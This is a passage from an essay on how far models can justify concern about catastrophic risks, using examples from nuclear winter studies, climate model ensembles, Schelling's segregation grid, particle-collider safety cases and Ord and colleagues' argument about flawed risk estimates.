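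Levins replied that his critics had misdescribed the argument. A useful model has a core, C, that may well be true, and a variable part, V, that the modeller adds for convenience. Suppose C and V₁ together imply the result R, C and V₂ imply it too, and so on. If the V's cover every possibility, one of them must be true, even if the modeller doesn't know which, so C alone implies R.

The brick example fits this pattern. The core is the brick's weight, its size and the height of the roof, and the variable part is the drag coefficient. The brick lands dangerously fast both with no drag and with twice the normal drag, so it is dangerous whichever coefficient in that range is correct. The paper's three corrected formulas vary gravity, rotation and relativity, but not the one thing that matters.

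When the V's don't cover every possibility, Levins claims only that confidence should grow as they cover more. He also says that modellers still need observation to choose the core and to test its predictions.

This reply meets the logical objection, but it shows only that the harm will follow if the core is true of the target. Someone still has to show that the core is true of the target, which is the second premise of the argument for concern. They also need a reason to think they varied the right assumptions, and no rule guarantees that they did. Harris reports that philosophers still disagree about what Levins's phrase about "independent lies" means and whether it is true.

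### Three models with the same mistake

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. If three landslide models each wrongly flag 30 per cent of harmless hillsides as dangerous, and their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly flag 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 of those hillsides, or 2.7 per cent. If one shared error causes all the false warnings, all three will wrongly flag the same 30 per cent.

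In the earlier example, a warning from one such model raised the estimated risk of a slide from 1 per cent to 2.9 per cent. Warnings from three such models raise it to about 21 per cent if their mistakes are independent. If the three models are copies of one another, the estimate stays at 2.9 per cent, because the second and third warnings add no evidence.

Sharing even some errors can make models agree on false warnings much more often. Suppose one shared error makes all the models warn falsely on the same 10 per cent of harmless hillsides, while the rest of their mistakes are independent. They will then all warn falsely on about 11 per cent, four times as many as if all their mistakes were independent. Adding more models that share the error can't bring the figure below 10 per cent.

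Wendy Parker examined this problem for climate projections in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). She asked whether agreement among models shows that a prediction is likely to be true, whether it should make scientists much more confident in it, and whether it makes their evidence more secure. She found that, for the climate models of the time, none of the arguments she considered supported these conclusions. One difficulty is that the collection consists of whatever models research groups can build and choose to submit, and nobody selects them to cover the full range of possibilities.

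Climate models also share computer code. In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, Kuma and two colleagues (2023) traced the ancestry of 167 models and found 12 main families. According to the magazine Eos, they concentrated on atmospheric physics because scientists think it contributes most to uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds. The three largest families supply about 70 per cent of the models in the CMIP6 collection, up from 52 per cent in the previous one, according to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024).

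Climate models that shared code sometimes produced similar results. Six CMIP6 models descended from one British model had similar feedbacks (the processes that amplify or reduce warming), and the family's estimate of warming was above average. When Kuma and colleagues weighted the models by family instead of equally, the estimated warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide fell by about 0.25°C.

But the two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, each covered a wide range of estimates. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium explains that modellers adjust the settings of a shared component separately for each model, which can change the results substantially. Counting shared components therefore doesn't measure how much independent evidence the models provide. A better test is whether the shared part could have produced the disputed result.

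This problem, like the hawkmoth effect, doesn't make global warming itself doubtful. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks the problem comes from relying on agreement among models, and that scientists can learn more from the same models by using them in other ways.

### The first nuclear winter calculation

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cause severe cooling over much of the world. It is a good test of the method because researchers have repeated the calculation for more than forty years, replacing one false assumption after another.

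A few studies in the 1960s mentioned that smoke might affect the climate, according to Physics Today, but nobody worked out the effect until 1982. That year, Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight would be lost if a war burned a million square kilometres of forest. They suggested that cities might produce even more smoke.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* in 1983. They adapted models of the dust from volcanic eruptions and found that after a war of several thousand megatons, the light reaching the ground could fall to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C. They also found that a war of only 100 megatons could have severe effects if the bombs fell on cities, which hold a great deal of fuel.

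Their one-dimensional climate model calculated how light and heat move up and down through a single column of air that stood for a whole region of the Earth. It had no winds or seasons, and it treated land and ocean separately, so no heat from the sea could reach the land. Turco, Toon and colleagues, in *Climate and Smoke* (1990), later described the results as first-order estimates and gave the original coolings as 10 to 25°C for land on average and 30 to 35°C for continental interiors.

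These simplifications biased the result in different directions. Leaving out heat from the ocean exaggerated the cooling, and so did spreading the smoke evenly, because real smoke would have gaps that let light through. But the model kept the smoke from rising as the Sun warmed it. Smoke that rises above the rain can stay up for years, so the modeled cooling was too short. The 1983 result was therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit, unlike the calculation about igniting the atmosphere.

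A rough calculation shows why the quantity of soot, the black, light-absorbing part of smoke, matters so much. If M grams of soot hang over each square metre of ground, and each gram absorbs as much light as a black sheet of about 5 square metres, the share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^(−5M). The table applies this formula to soot spread evenly over the northern hemisphere with the Sun overhead.

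| Soot (million tonnes) | Sunlight getting through |
|---|---|
| 150 | 5% |
| 75 | 23% |
| 15 | 75% |
| 5 | 91% |

Halving the largest amount lets through more than four times as much light. Two researchers who agree about all the atmospheric physics could therefore still disagree about whether a war would bring a disaster or a cold summer, if they assumed different amounts.

Sagan (1983) went directly to the third grade of concern. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers had to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could trigger a climatic catastrophe. He also raised the possibility of human extinction. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a critic's blog, quotes George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as calling nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember.

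### Adding winds, oceans and seasons

In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) replaced the single-column model with a three-dimensional one from the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In their model, winds spread the smoke, rain washed some of it out and the ocean warmed the coasts. Average summer temperatures on land in the middle latitudes fell by roughly 10 to 15°C, and a war in winter had a much smaller effect. People began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

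Thompson and Schneider concluded that the chance of a worldwide apocalypse was vanishingly small, but not that the climate would be safe. A sharp cold spell in July can destroy a harvest without freezing a continent, and people in countries far from the fighting could go hungry.

In other three-dimensional models, sunlight heated the smoke, which then rose, spread into the southern hemisphere and lasted longer. By 1990, Turco and colleagues estimated that land under the smoke would cool by an average of 10 to 20°C, somewhat less than their original upper figure, and that temperatures in some places could still fall to freezing in summer.

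Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov returned to the question in 2007 with a climate model that included a full ocean and the upper atmosphere. They assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere. In the model, the world cooled by 7 to 8°C on average, and temperatures fell by more than 20°C over large parts of North America and more than 30°C over much of Eurasia. After ten years the world was still about 4°C colder than before the war.

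*The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* contrasts a single-digit cooling from Robock with the −25°C of the original warning and treats the difference as a retreat. But global averages include the ocean, which cools slowly, while the 1983 figure was a temperature on land. The amount of soot also matters. Robock and colleagues separately modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, assuming 5 million tonnes of soot, and found a global cooling of 1.25°C. We can infer very little from that result about a war with thirty times as much soot.

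In 2019, Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the simulation of the large war with a different climate model, in which soot particles could grow and fall out faster. The soot disappeared sooner than in Robock's model, but the cooling in the first few years was greater. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, calls this work a replay of the 1983 study with modern climate models and an updated threat.

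### Simulating the fires

All these climate models use soot as an input. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke in the war between India and Pakistan before running a climate model.

The researchers first simulated 5 million tonnes of soot at high altitude, as Robock and colleagues had done, and found a similar effect on the climate. They then used the soot from their own simulated fires. These fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain and snow remove it quickly. The cooling in these later simulations was much smaller, and none of them produced a nuclear winter.

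The two groups therefore agreed about the effects of high-altitude soot but disagreed about how much would get there. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that Reisner's simulation gave the fire too little fuel, because it used a suburban part of Atlanta to represent densely built cities in South Asia. They also thought the simulation was too short and left out the heat that rising smoke gains when water vapour condenses. Reisner and colleagues replied that denser fuel didn't change their conclusion. In 2020 a group at the Livermore laboratory led by Benjamin Wagman found that fuel density could matter a great deal, because hot fires in dense fuel sent soot much higher than fires in sparse fuel.

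Real fires have provided evidence for both sides. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in Asia. The smoke mostly stayed below about 6 kilometres and did not damage those harvests. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in western Canada reached the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, and satellite measurements showed it rising to about 23 kilometres as the Sun warmed it. These observations confirm that sunlight can lift smoke, but only after something else has carried it high enough to escape the rain. Neither case shows whether a burning city would carry smoke that high.

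### Which parts of the warning survived

| Study | Assumption changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | Starting point: one column of air, no winds or seasons | Land cools by 10–25°C on average |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Winds, seasons and heat from the ocean | Mid-latitude land cools by roughly 10–15°C in summer, much less in winter |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007, large war | Full ocean and upper atmosphere; 150 million tonnes of soot | World cools by 7–8°C, parts of Eurasia by over 30°C; effects last more than ten years |
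| Robock and colleagues, 2007, regional war | Only 5 million tonnes of soot | World cools by 1.25°C |
| Coupe and colleagues, 2019 | Different climate model; soot particles grow | Similar to the large war of 2007 |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | Simulated fires decide how much soot rises | Regional war causes no nuclear winter |

The best-supported part of the warning is a conditional claim, of the kind Weisberg describes, that if a very large amount of soot reaches the upper atmosphere and stays there, the land will cool severely. This claim held when modellers added winds, seasons and an ocean, and when they changed the climate model. Its core is ordinary physics, since soot absorbs sunlight and shaded land cools. Even Reisner's group, which was arguing against the warning, reproduced the earlier result for 5 million tonnes of soot.

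The predictions of near-uniform freezing and possible extinction lost most of their support once models included the ocean and the seasons. The predicted severity now varies greatly with the month of the war and the distance from the coast. Better models also made one part of the warning more serious. The predicted duration increased from months to years because the original model had left out the heating that lifts the smoke.

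The forecast for an actual war is much less well supported than the conditional claim. It requires estimates of how much fuel is in the target areas, how much of it burns, how much soot it makes and how much of the soot rises above the weather. These quantities are multiplied together, so if all four estimates were too high or all too low by a factor of two, the final figure for soot would be off by a factor of sixteen in the same direction.

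Agreement between the climate models of 2007 and 2019 can't reduce this uncertainty, because both started with the same 150 million tonnes of soot. Toon and Turco, who helped write the 1983 study, also later helped estimate how much soot modern arsenals could produce. Two climate models that use those estimates are therefore less independent than they look, though this doesn't make the estimates wrong.

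The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) supports this division. Congress requested the study in 2021, according to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), and the study left out radioactive fallout. The committee traced four scenarios, from a single explosion to a large exchange, through the fuel available to burn, the fires, the rising smoke and the effects on climate. It found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage.

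Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the study's launch, the National Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". This is sound advice for estimating the effects of a typical war. But someone deciding how much a catastrophe matters also has to consider the extreme cases, because the disagreement over soot is too large to rule them out as possible outcomes.

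The National Academies also recommended projects in which several groups run their models on the same problem and compare the results. If every model uses the same quantity of soot, the comparison will mostly test the part of the argument that has already survived many changes. Comparing fire models would be more useful, provided that they differ in the fuel they assume and how they treat rising smoke, and that someone first checks them against satellite measurements of large fires.

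## Models that show only that a harm is possible

Researchers on nuclear winter wanted to know how cold it would get. Other modellers, whose models are too unlike the systems they represent to forecast anything, claim only to have shown that an outcome can happen. If the outcome is harmful, they are making a *possibility claim*, meaning that they state that the harm could occur, but not how likely it is.

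### Schelling's grid

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known model of this kind in 1969 and 1971, to study how cities become racially segregated. He put households of two colours on a checkerboard. In the version that *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* describes, each household prefers a square where at least half of its eight neighbours are the same colour as itself.

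The table shows this rule in a town of 16 squares, with seven X households, seven O households and two empty squares, marked by dots. A household's neighbours are the households in the squares around it, including the diagonal ones. If fewer than half of them are of its own kind, it moves to the empty square where the largest share of its neighbours would be.

| Start | After four moves | After six moves |
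|---|---|---|
| · O X O | O O X X | O O X X |
| O X O X | O · O X | O O · X |
| X O X O | X · X O | X X · O |
| · X O X | X X O O | X X O O |

At the start, eight of the fourteen households are discontented. The O in the top right corner has only one O among its three neighbours, so it moves to the top left corner, where it has two. The X in the bottom right corner moves to the bottom left for the same reason. The empty top right corner now has mostly X neighbours, so an X from the middle of the town moves there, and an O from the middle moves to the bottom right corner. After two more moves everyone is content.

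Every household would have accepted an even mix, but the households have sorted themselves into four blocks. The share of neighbouring pairs that match has risen from 44 to 67 per cent, and the households in the corners have no neighbours of the other kind. Other orders of moves can produce other patterns. The result also depends on the threshold. If each household wanted only a third of its neighbours to be like itself, nobody in the starting town would move.

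Segregation also appears in versions with more tolerant households. Pancs and Vriend (2003) found that it arises even if everyone strictly prefers perfect integration. In *Segregation That No One Seeks*, Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2012) found it even when households prefer to be in the minority, as long as they care about the make-up of their wider community.

### Learning from an imaginary city

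The checkerboard model leaves out rents, wages, mortgage lenders and the laws that kept black families out of white districts, so it can't explain why Chicago is segregated. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that people can still learn from it. He calls a model *minimal* if it isn't similar to the real world and doesn't follow accepted regularities. In his view, people learn from a model when it gives them a good reason to change their confidence in a hypothesis about the world, not when it merely gives them the idea for one.

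He thinks a minimal model can teach people something about what must or can't happen. Suppose a councillor is sure that a city can't become segregated unless many residents want to live apart. If she works through the grid and gets segregation that nobody wanted, she should be less sure. She hasn't learned how often this happens or whether it happened in her own city. Philosophers use the term *how-possibly explanation* for an account of how an outcome could come about.

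The economist Robert Sugden had earlier claimed more for Schelling's model. He regards the checkerboard as a *credible world*, an imaginary city that could be real given what we know about people, much as the events of a realistic novel could have happened. Real cities and checkerboard cities are both segregated, and mild preferences cause the segregation in the checkerboard cities. Sugden thinks this gives some support to the claim that mild preferences also help cause it in real ones. The reasoning resembles an inference from several cities to another, except that some of the cities are imaginary.

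Fumagalli (2016) argues in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* that we can learn nothing about the world from models of this kind, not even what is possible. If the grid doesn't resemble a real city in any relevant way, it gives the councillor no reason to change her mind about real cities. She may have a reason if she adds that real people care who their neighbours are and can move, but then she is relying on a link between the model and the world, and the model is no longer minimal.

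This seems right about real cities, but the councillor's belief may rest on the more general principle that the pattern in a group must reflect what its members want. The grid is a counterexample to that principle, and a counterexample doesn't have to resemble Chicago. Without the principle, she needs another reason to think that real cities can't segregate in this way. To suspect that her own city segregated this way, she needs facts about its residents, such as surveys of their preferences.

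If a farmer is certain that spraying can't increase the number of pests, Volterra's equations for pests and ladybirds should make him doubt it. But he would have to count insects in his own orchard to find out whether he has a problem.

### Shown to be possible, or merely not ruled out

In *What's the worst case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz proposed a method for handling possibility claims. The method depends on distinguishing between showing that an outcome is possible and failing to rule it out.

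Suppose the parcel on the edge of the roof comes from a shop that sells only brass weights, which cost £9 and weigh 2 kilograms each, and paper lanterns, which cost £5 each. The label gives the total price as £45. Until someone does the arithmetic, neither three weights nor five has been ruled out. Three weights cost £27, and no whole number of lanterns costs the remaining £18, so the parcel can't contain three. Five weights cost £45, so the parcel could contain five and weigh 10 kilograms. It could also contain nine lanterns and weigh almost nothing.

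In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) explains that to verify a possibility is to show that it is consistent with what we know, which is much less than showing that it is true. In these terms, the sum *falsifies* the possibility of three weights and *verifies* the possibility of five.

Nobody can fully calculate how a climate or an economy will behave, so many imagined harms remain neither verified nor falsified. A few can be ruled out, however. Betz cites work by James Hansen and colleagues, who concluded in 2013 that this is true of the most extreme forms of runaway greenhouse warming.

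Some harms have been neither shown to be possible nor ruled out, so "the worst case" can mean either the worst harm shown to be possible or the worst that nobody has ruled out. A planner who considers only the harms shown to be possible may prepare for too little. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, lists neglecting relevant possibilities as a typical mistake of people who plan with scenarios.

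A simulation can show that an outcome is possible if all of the model's assumptions could be true together, given everything we know, because anything that follows from them could then be true as well. But climate models contain assumptions that scientists know to be false, which is the basis of Betz's objection to using them to verify possibilities.

1. A simulation shows that an outcome is consistent with the model's assumptions.
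2. We know that some of those assumptions are false, so the assumptions as a whole contradict what we know.
3. Therefore the simulation doesn't show that the outcome is consistent with what we know.

Someone whose forecast has failed can't always defend it by saying it was only meant to show what could happen. For example, the formula that ignores air resistance gives the falling sheet of paper a landing speed of 24 metres per second, which is impossible for a flat sheet falling through still air.

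Betz's objection means that the simulation no longer supports the claim that the outcome is possible, though the outcome may still be possible. Modellers can sometimes restore that support by replacing the false assumption with a true one and getting the same result, as with the brick, which lands hard whether or not the model includes air. This is much harder to do for the many simplifications in a climate model. Betz has explored whether such models could count as imperfect versions of Sugden's credible worlds.

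Joel Katzav also wants scientists to assess climate models for real possibilities, but claims from models with false assumptions are more likely to pass his test. He defines a claim as epistemically possible if we don't know it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of "the basic way things are". He thinks this allows scientists to use the full range of climate models. In *A possibilistic epistemology of climate modeling*, he adds that scientists should ask how remote each possibility is and treat the possibilities as potentialities of the actual climate system.

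Suppose a model that represents clouds crudely simulates a large rise in sea level. Betz would want an argument that the crude representation doesn't invalidate the result before he called the rise a verified possibility. Katzav could accept the rise as possible if it fits the basic physics and nobody knows it to be false, and would then ask how remote the possibility is.

They also differ over what a possibility is. Betz thinks we can judge what could really happen only by asking what is consistent with our knowledge, so asking separately about the system's real potential wouldn't help a decision-maker.

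Katzav's test is easier to use, but it will accept some outcomes that a more detailed calculation would exclude. A person who knew only roughly how things fall, and had never seen paper drop, might accept 24 metres per second as a possible speed for the sheet. Betz's test avoids this problem but leaves many genuine dangers unverified for a long time.

Corey Dethier rejects the possibilist approach in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*. He points out that climate scientists regularly use groups of models to calculate probabilities, which would make no sense if the results carried no information about probability. Whether a model's results carry such information has to be settled case by case. Schelling's grid has no record of true and false warnings, but the landslide model's rates of both were known, so treating its warnings as bare possibilities would have discarded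 information about probability.

### Why possibilities are cheap

The main objection to acting on claims that a harm is possible is that anyone can make them. People can imagine how almost any action, even dropping a pencil, could lead to a catastrophe. Models have the same problem, because modellers who choose their own assumptions can usually get the outcome they want. For example, Schelling's town segregates if households want half of their neighbours to be like themselves, but stays mixed if they want only a third.

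The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) calls such reasoning a *mere possibility argument* in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper about nanotechnology (the engineering of very small structures). Its negative form is as follows.

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore A should not happen.

Hansson doesn't think such arguments are always bad. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but the visitor should still put it down.

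A less convincing case concerns tiny devices that would carry drugs to the organ that needs them. A critic wants to stop the research because the devices might prove severely toxic after years of use. But if the research stops, patients might die of diseases that the devices would have cured. For any imagined harm from acting, it is usually possible to imagine an equal harm from not acting, and then neither possibility is a reason to prefer one course to the other.

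Hansson turns this into two tests. The *test of alternative effects* is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. For example, brain implants might let someone control another person's behaviour, but they might also let a paralysed person move. The *test of alternative causes* is whether the harm is just as plausible without the action. Critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could do this, including those that would be funded instead of nanotechnology.

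If the opposing possibilities are equal, the original argument fails, but that doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. A critic of the drug devices then loses that argument for stopping the research, but its supporters still need a reason to fund it.

The warning about the pistol passes both tests. Pistols fire when people pull the trigger, and there is no comparable story in which putting one down kills the visitor. He also loses nothing of value by putting it down. Knowledge of how pistols work breaks the symmetry. A how-possibly model can help in the same way if it describes a route from the action to the harm and there is no equally credible route from avoiding the action to a comparable harm. Someone still has to check that the parts of the route exist in the target.

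Both tests depend on judging that one possibility is "not less plausible" than another, so people who disagree about plausibility will also disagree about the result. Betz regards these symmetry arguments as weak and preliminary, because more detailed considerations can make them obsolete. They are most useful early on, when little else is available.

### A melting ice sheet and a phone network

Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, builds the two symmetry tests into a longer procedure. People first look for possibilities that point in different directions. Scientists then examine these and may refute some. The symmetry tests come next, and then people judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. A possibility is more serious if it involves something new, if its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and if it disturbs a complex system.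 Finally, people look for a course of action that they could defend in retrospect, however things turned out.

Precautionary principles are rules for acting against a serious harm before the evidence is complete. Hopster (2021) argues in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that these rules should apply only to realistic possibilities, and gives examples of both realistic and unrealistic ones.

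His serious example is the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres in the long run. Scientists don't know how fast the ice will melt or exactly how much warming would start a collapse, but a collapse would probably be irreversible once it started.

Suppose someone argues for limiting global warming because an Antarctic ice sheet might collapse. An opponent might apply the test of alternative effects and reply that warmer air can bring more snow to Antarctica. But snow doesn't stop warm seawater from melting the ice sheet where it meets the sea, so the two possibilities aren't equally plausible. The warning also passes the test of alternative causes, because further warming makes a collapse more likely, even though one might happen without it. The possibility is also serious by Hansson's other standards, since a collapse would disturb a complex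 system and affect coasts worldwide for centuries.

Hopster's example of an idle fear is that 5G phone networks damage people's health, for which he sees no credible scientific basis. Without evidence, someone can just as easily imagine that faster connections save lives by getting help to patients sooner. People could also raise the same fear about older phone networks, which use radio waves too. The fear fails both tests. A 5G network is new and can cover a whole country, so someone who applied Hansson's signs of seriousness without the tests might take the fear seriously. It would stop being idle if researchers found a way that the signals could injure people.

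A possibility claim alone supports only the first grade of concern, paying attention. Even then, it must pass the symmetry tests, because nobody can attend to every imaginable harm. Justifying an investigation also requires some reason to think that the route to the harm exists in the target, and a question whose answer could change what people do. Burdensome precautions require evidence about how likely the harm is and whether the precautions would prevent it. The visitor to the arms factory doesn't need that evidence, because he loses nothing by putting the pistol down.

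## Whether doubt about a model makes the risk larger or smaller

Many risk assessments go beyond saying that a disaster is possible and estimate its probability. The estimate might be one in a billion in a safety report, or 30 per cent in a warning. Someone who doubts the model behind the estimate has to decide whether to raise or lower it. Critics of a warning usually assume that doubt makes the risk smaller, while people who favour caution often argue that it makes the risk larger.

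### One in a billion

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, which isn't quite what readers want to know.

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, so its total probability is the sum of the two:

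P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only this quantity, and readers have to estimate the others themselves.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The same reasoning applies to a report that calls a disaster impossible, because the disaster is impossible only if the report is right.

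A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals, and many papers have flaws that don't require retraction. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get the dose of a drug wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases.

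Doubt about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion tends to raise the estimate, because practically any other figure would be higher. A flaw in the argument might have exaggerated the danger, but correcting it could lower the estimate by no more than one in a billion. The paper accepts that doubt lowers very high estimates.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The theory has to be adequate for the problem, the model has to apply the theory adequately to the case, and the calculations have to be correct. If mistakes in calculation don't depend on the other two, then

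P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

For instance, if the three probabilities are 99, 95 and 99 per cent, the argument has about a 7 per cent chance of failing somewhere.

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old has been cited as a failure of theory. He based it on the flow of heat out of the Earth, when nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

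Their example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, and got 15 million. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

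Eight years earlier, physicists at the same laboratory had calculated that a bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere. They exaggerated every uncertain quantity, which protected them against wrong numbers but would not have protected them against a missing reaction. "Probing the Improbable" therefore argues that using the most pessimistic values isn't enough. It recommends that independent groups also repeat the calculations, and that a separate team try to show that there is a danger.

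### Two particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared it could create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Arnon Dar and colleagues pointed out in 1999 that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. They calculated from the survival of the stars that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

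Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk they calculated. There was in fact a gap in the reasoning, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, everyone able to think about them would be living on a planet that had escaped. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they found an even lower risk, below one in a trillion a year.

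Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano protected their safety case for the Large Hadron Collider against this kind of failure by giving three arguments in sequence. First, any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous when black holes made by cosmic rays were harmless. Known physics makes this unlikely. Third, if they did lose their charge, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If the three arguments were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

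Ord and colleagues still thought the collider needed more analysis. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people then alive would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it bold to assume this without a further argument.

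That figure is the weakest part of their case, because nobody has a standard method for estimating the risk that remains if a safety argument fails. Even if the argument were flawed, the collider would still have to produce a black hole that was stable and grew fast. A physicist might reasonably put the probability of this well below 0.15 per cent, but would have to give reasons, which the safety report didn't include.

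Another objection is that the reasoning also seems to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. The paper's reply is that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two expected losses cancel. This reply applies Hansson's test of alternative effects to very small probabilities. The collider is different because some physicists had proposed theories in which its collisions would produce black holes or strange matter.

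They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take a reported risk of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10 per cent chance that the true risk is one in a million still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

### Applying the formula to a warning

The same formula works for a model that predicts a danger. Suppose a model puts the risk of a dam's failing at 30 per cent. An engineer thinks the model has only a 20 per cent chance of being adequate, and that if it isn't, the risk is 1 per cent. Her estimate should be

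0.30 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.068,

or 6.8 per cent. The table compares this with what happens when one of the figures is different.

| Risk according to the model | Chance that the model is adequate | Risk if it isn't | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 1% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 20% | 0 | 6% |
| 30% | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| One in a million | 20% | 1% | 0.8% |

The engineer's doubt lowers her estimate of the risk from the model's 30 per cent to 6.8 per cent. If the model's figure had been one in a million, the same doubt would have raised her estimate to 0.8 per cent. In both cases, her estimate moves towards the 1 per cent she would believe if she knew the model was inadequate. Whether doubt about a model raises or lowers the estimate therefore depends on whether the model's figure is lower or higher than the figure other evidence supports.

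A critic who says the model is probably wrong has not shown that the risk is negligible. Even if he is sure that the dam is perfectly safe whenever the model is inadequate, a 20 per cent chance that the model is adequate leaves a 6 per cent risk. If he uses the engineer's figures instead, the chance that the model is adequate must fall to about 3 per cent before the risk falls to 2 per cent.

If the model is certainly inadequate, its 30 per cent drops out of the calculation and only the 1 per cent is left. The model's failure is then an undercutting defeater, and the estimate has to come from other evidence, such as inspections or the record of similar dams. If one in ten dams of that type and age had failed, the risk would be 10 per cent, however bad the model was. If there is no other evidence, the formula gives no figure, and using zero for the missing value would be as arbitrary as using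 30 per cent.

Adequacy is a matter of degree, and a model whose exact figure is wrong may still carry information, as the landslide model did. When it does, the estimate of the risk if the model is inadequate should still give some weight to the model's warning, so it will be higher than the estimate before anyone had built the model.

### When damage accelerates

Doubt can also increase the expected harm while leaving the best estimate unchanged. Suppose the damage from global warming rises with the square of the temperature increase, so that an increase of 3 degrees does 9 units of damage. If increases of 2 and 4 degrees are equally likely, the average is still 3, but the expected damage is (4 + 16)/2, which is 10. If increases of 1 and 5 degrees are equally likely, the expected damage is 13. The expected damage grows because warming above the average adds more damage than an equally large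 shortfall avoids.

The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, concluded that uncertainty was a reason for a more demanding long-term policy, citing an asymmetry between good and bad surprises (quoted in Global Dashboard, 2007).

The effect depends on how damage grows. The spread makes no difference to expected harm if damage is proportional to T, and reduces it if damage levels off. For example, suppose 2 metres of floodwater ruin 90 per cent of a house's contents and 3 metres or more ruin everything. A flood that is certain to be 3 metres deep destroys everything, but one that is equally likely to be 2 or 4 metres deep destroys only 95 per cent on average.

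The argument also requires the average to stay the same, but people who distrust a model often think its estimates are too high. If a critic replaces a firm estimate of 3 degrees with an even chance of 1 or 4, the average falls to 2.5 and the expected damage falls from 9 to 8.5. The greater spread offsets most of the benefit of the lower average.

### Feedbacks and long tails

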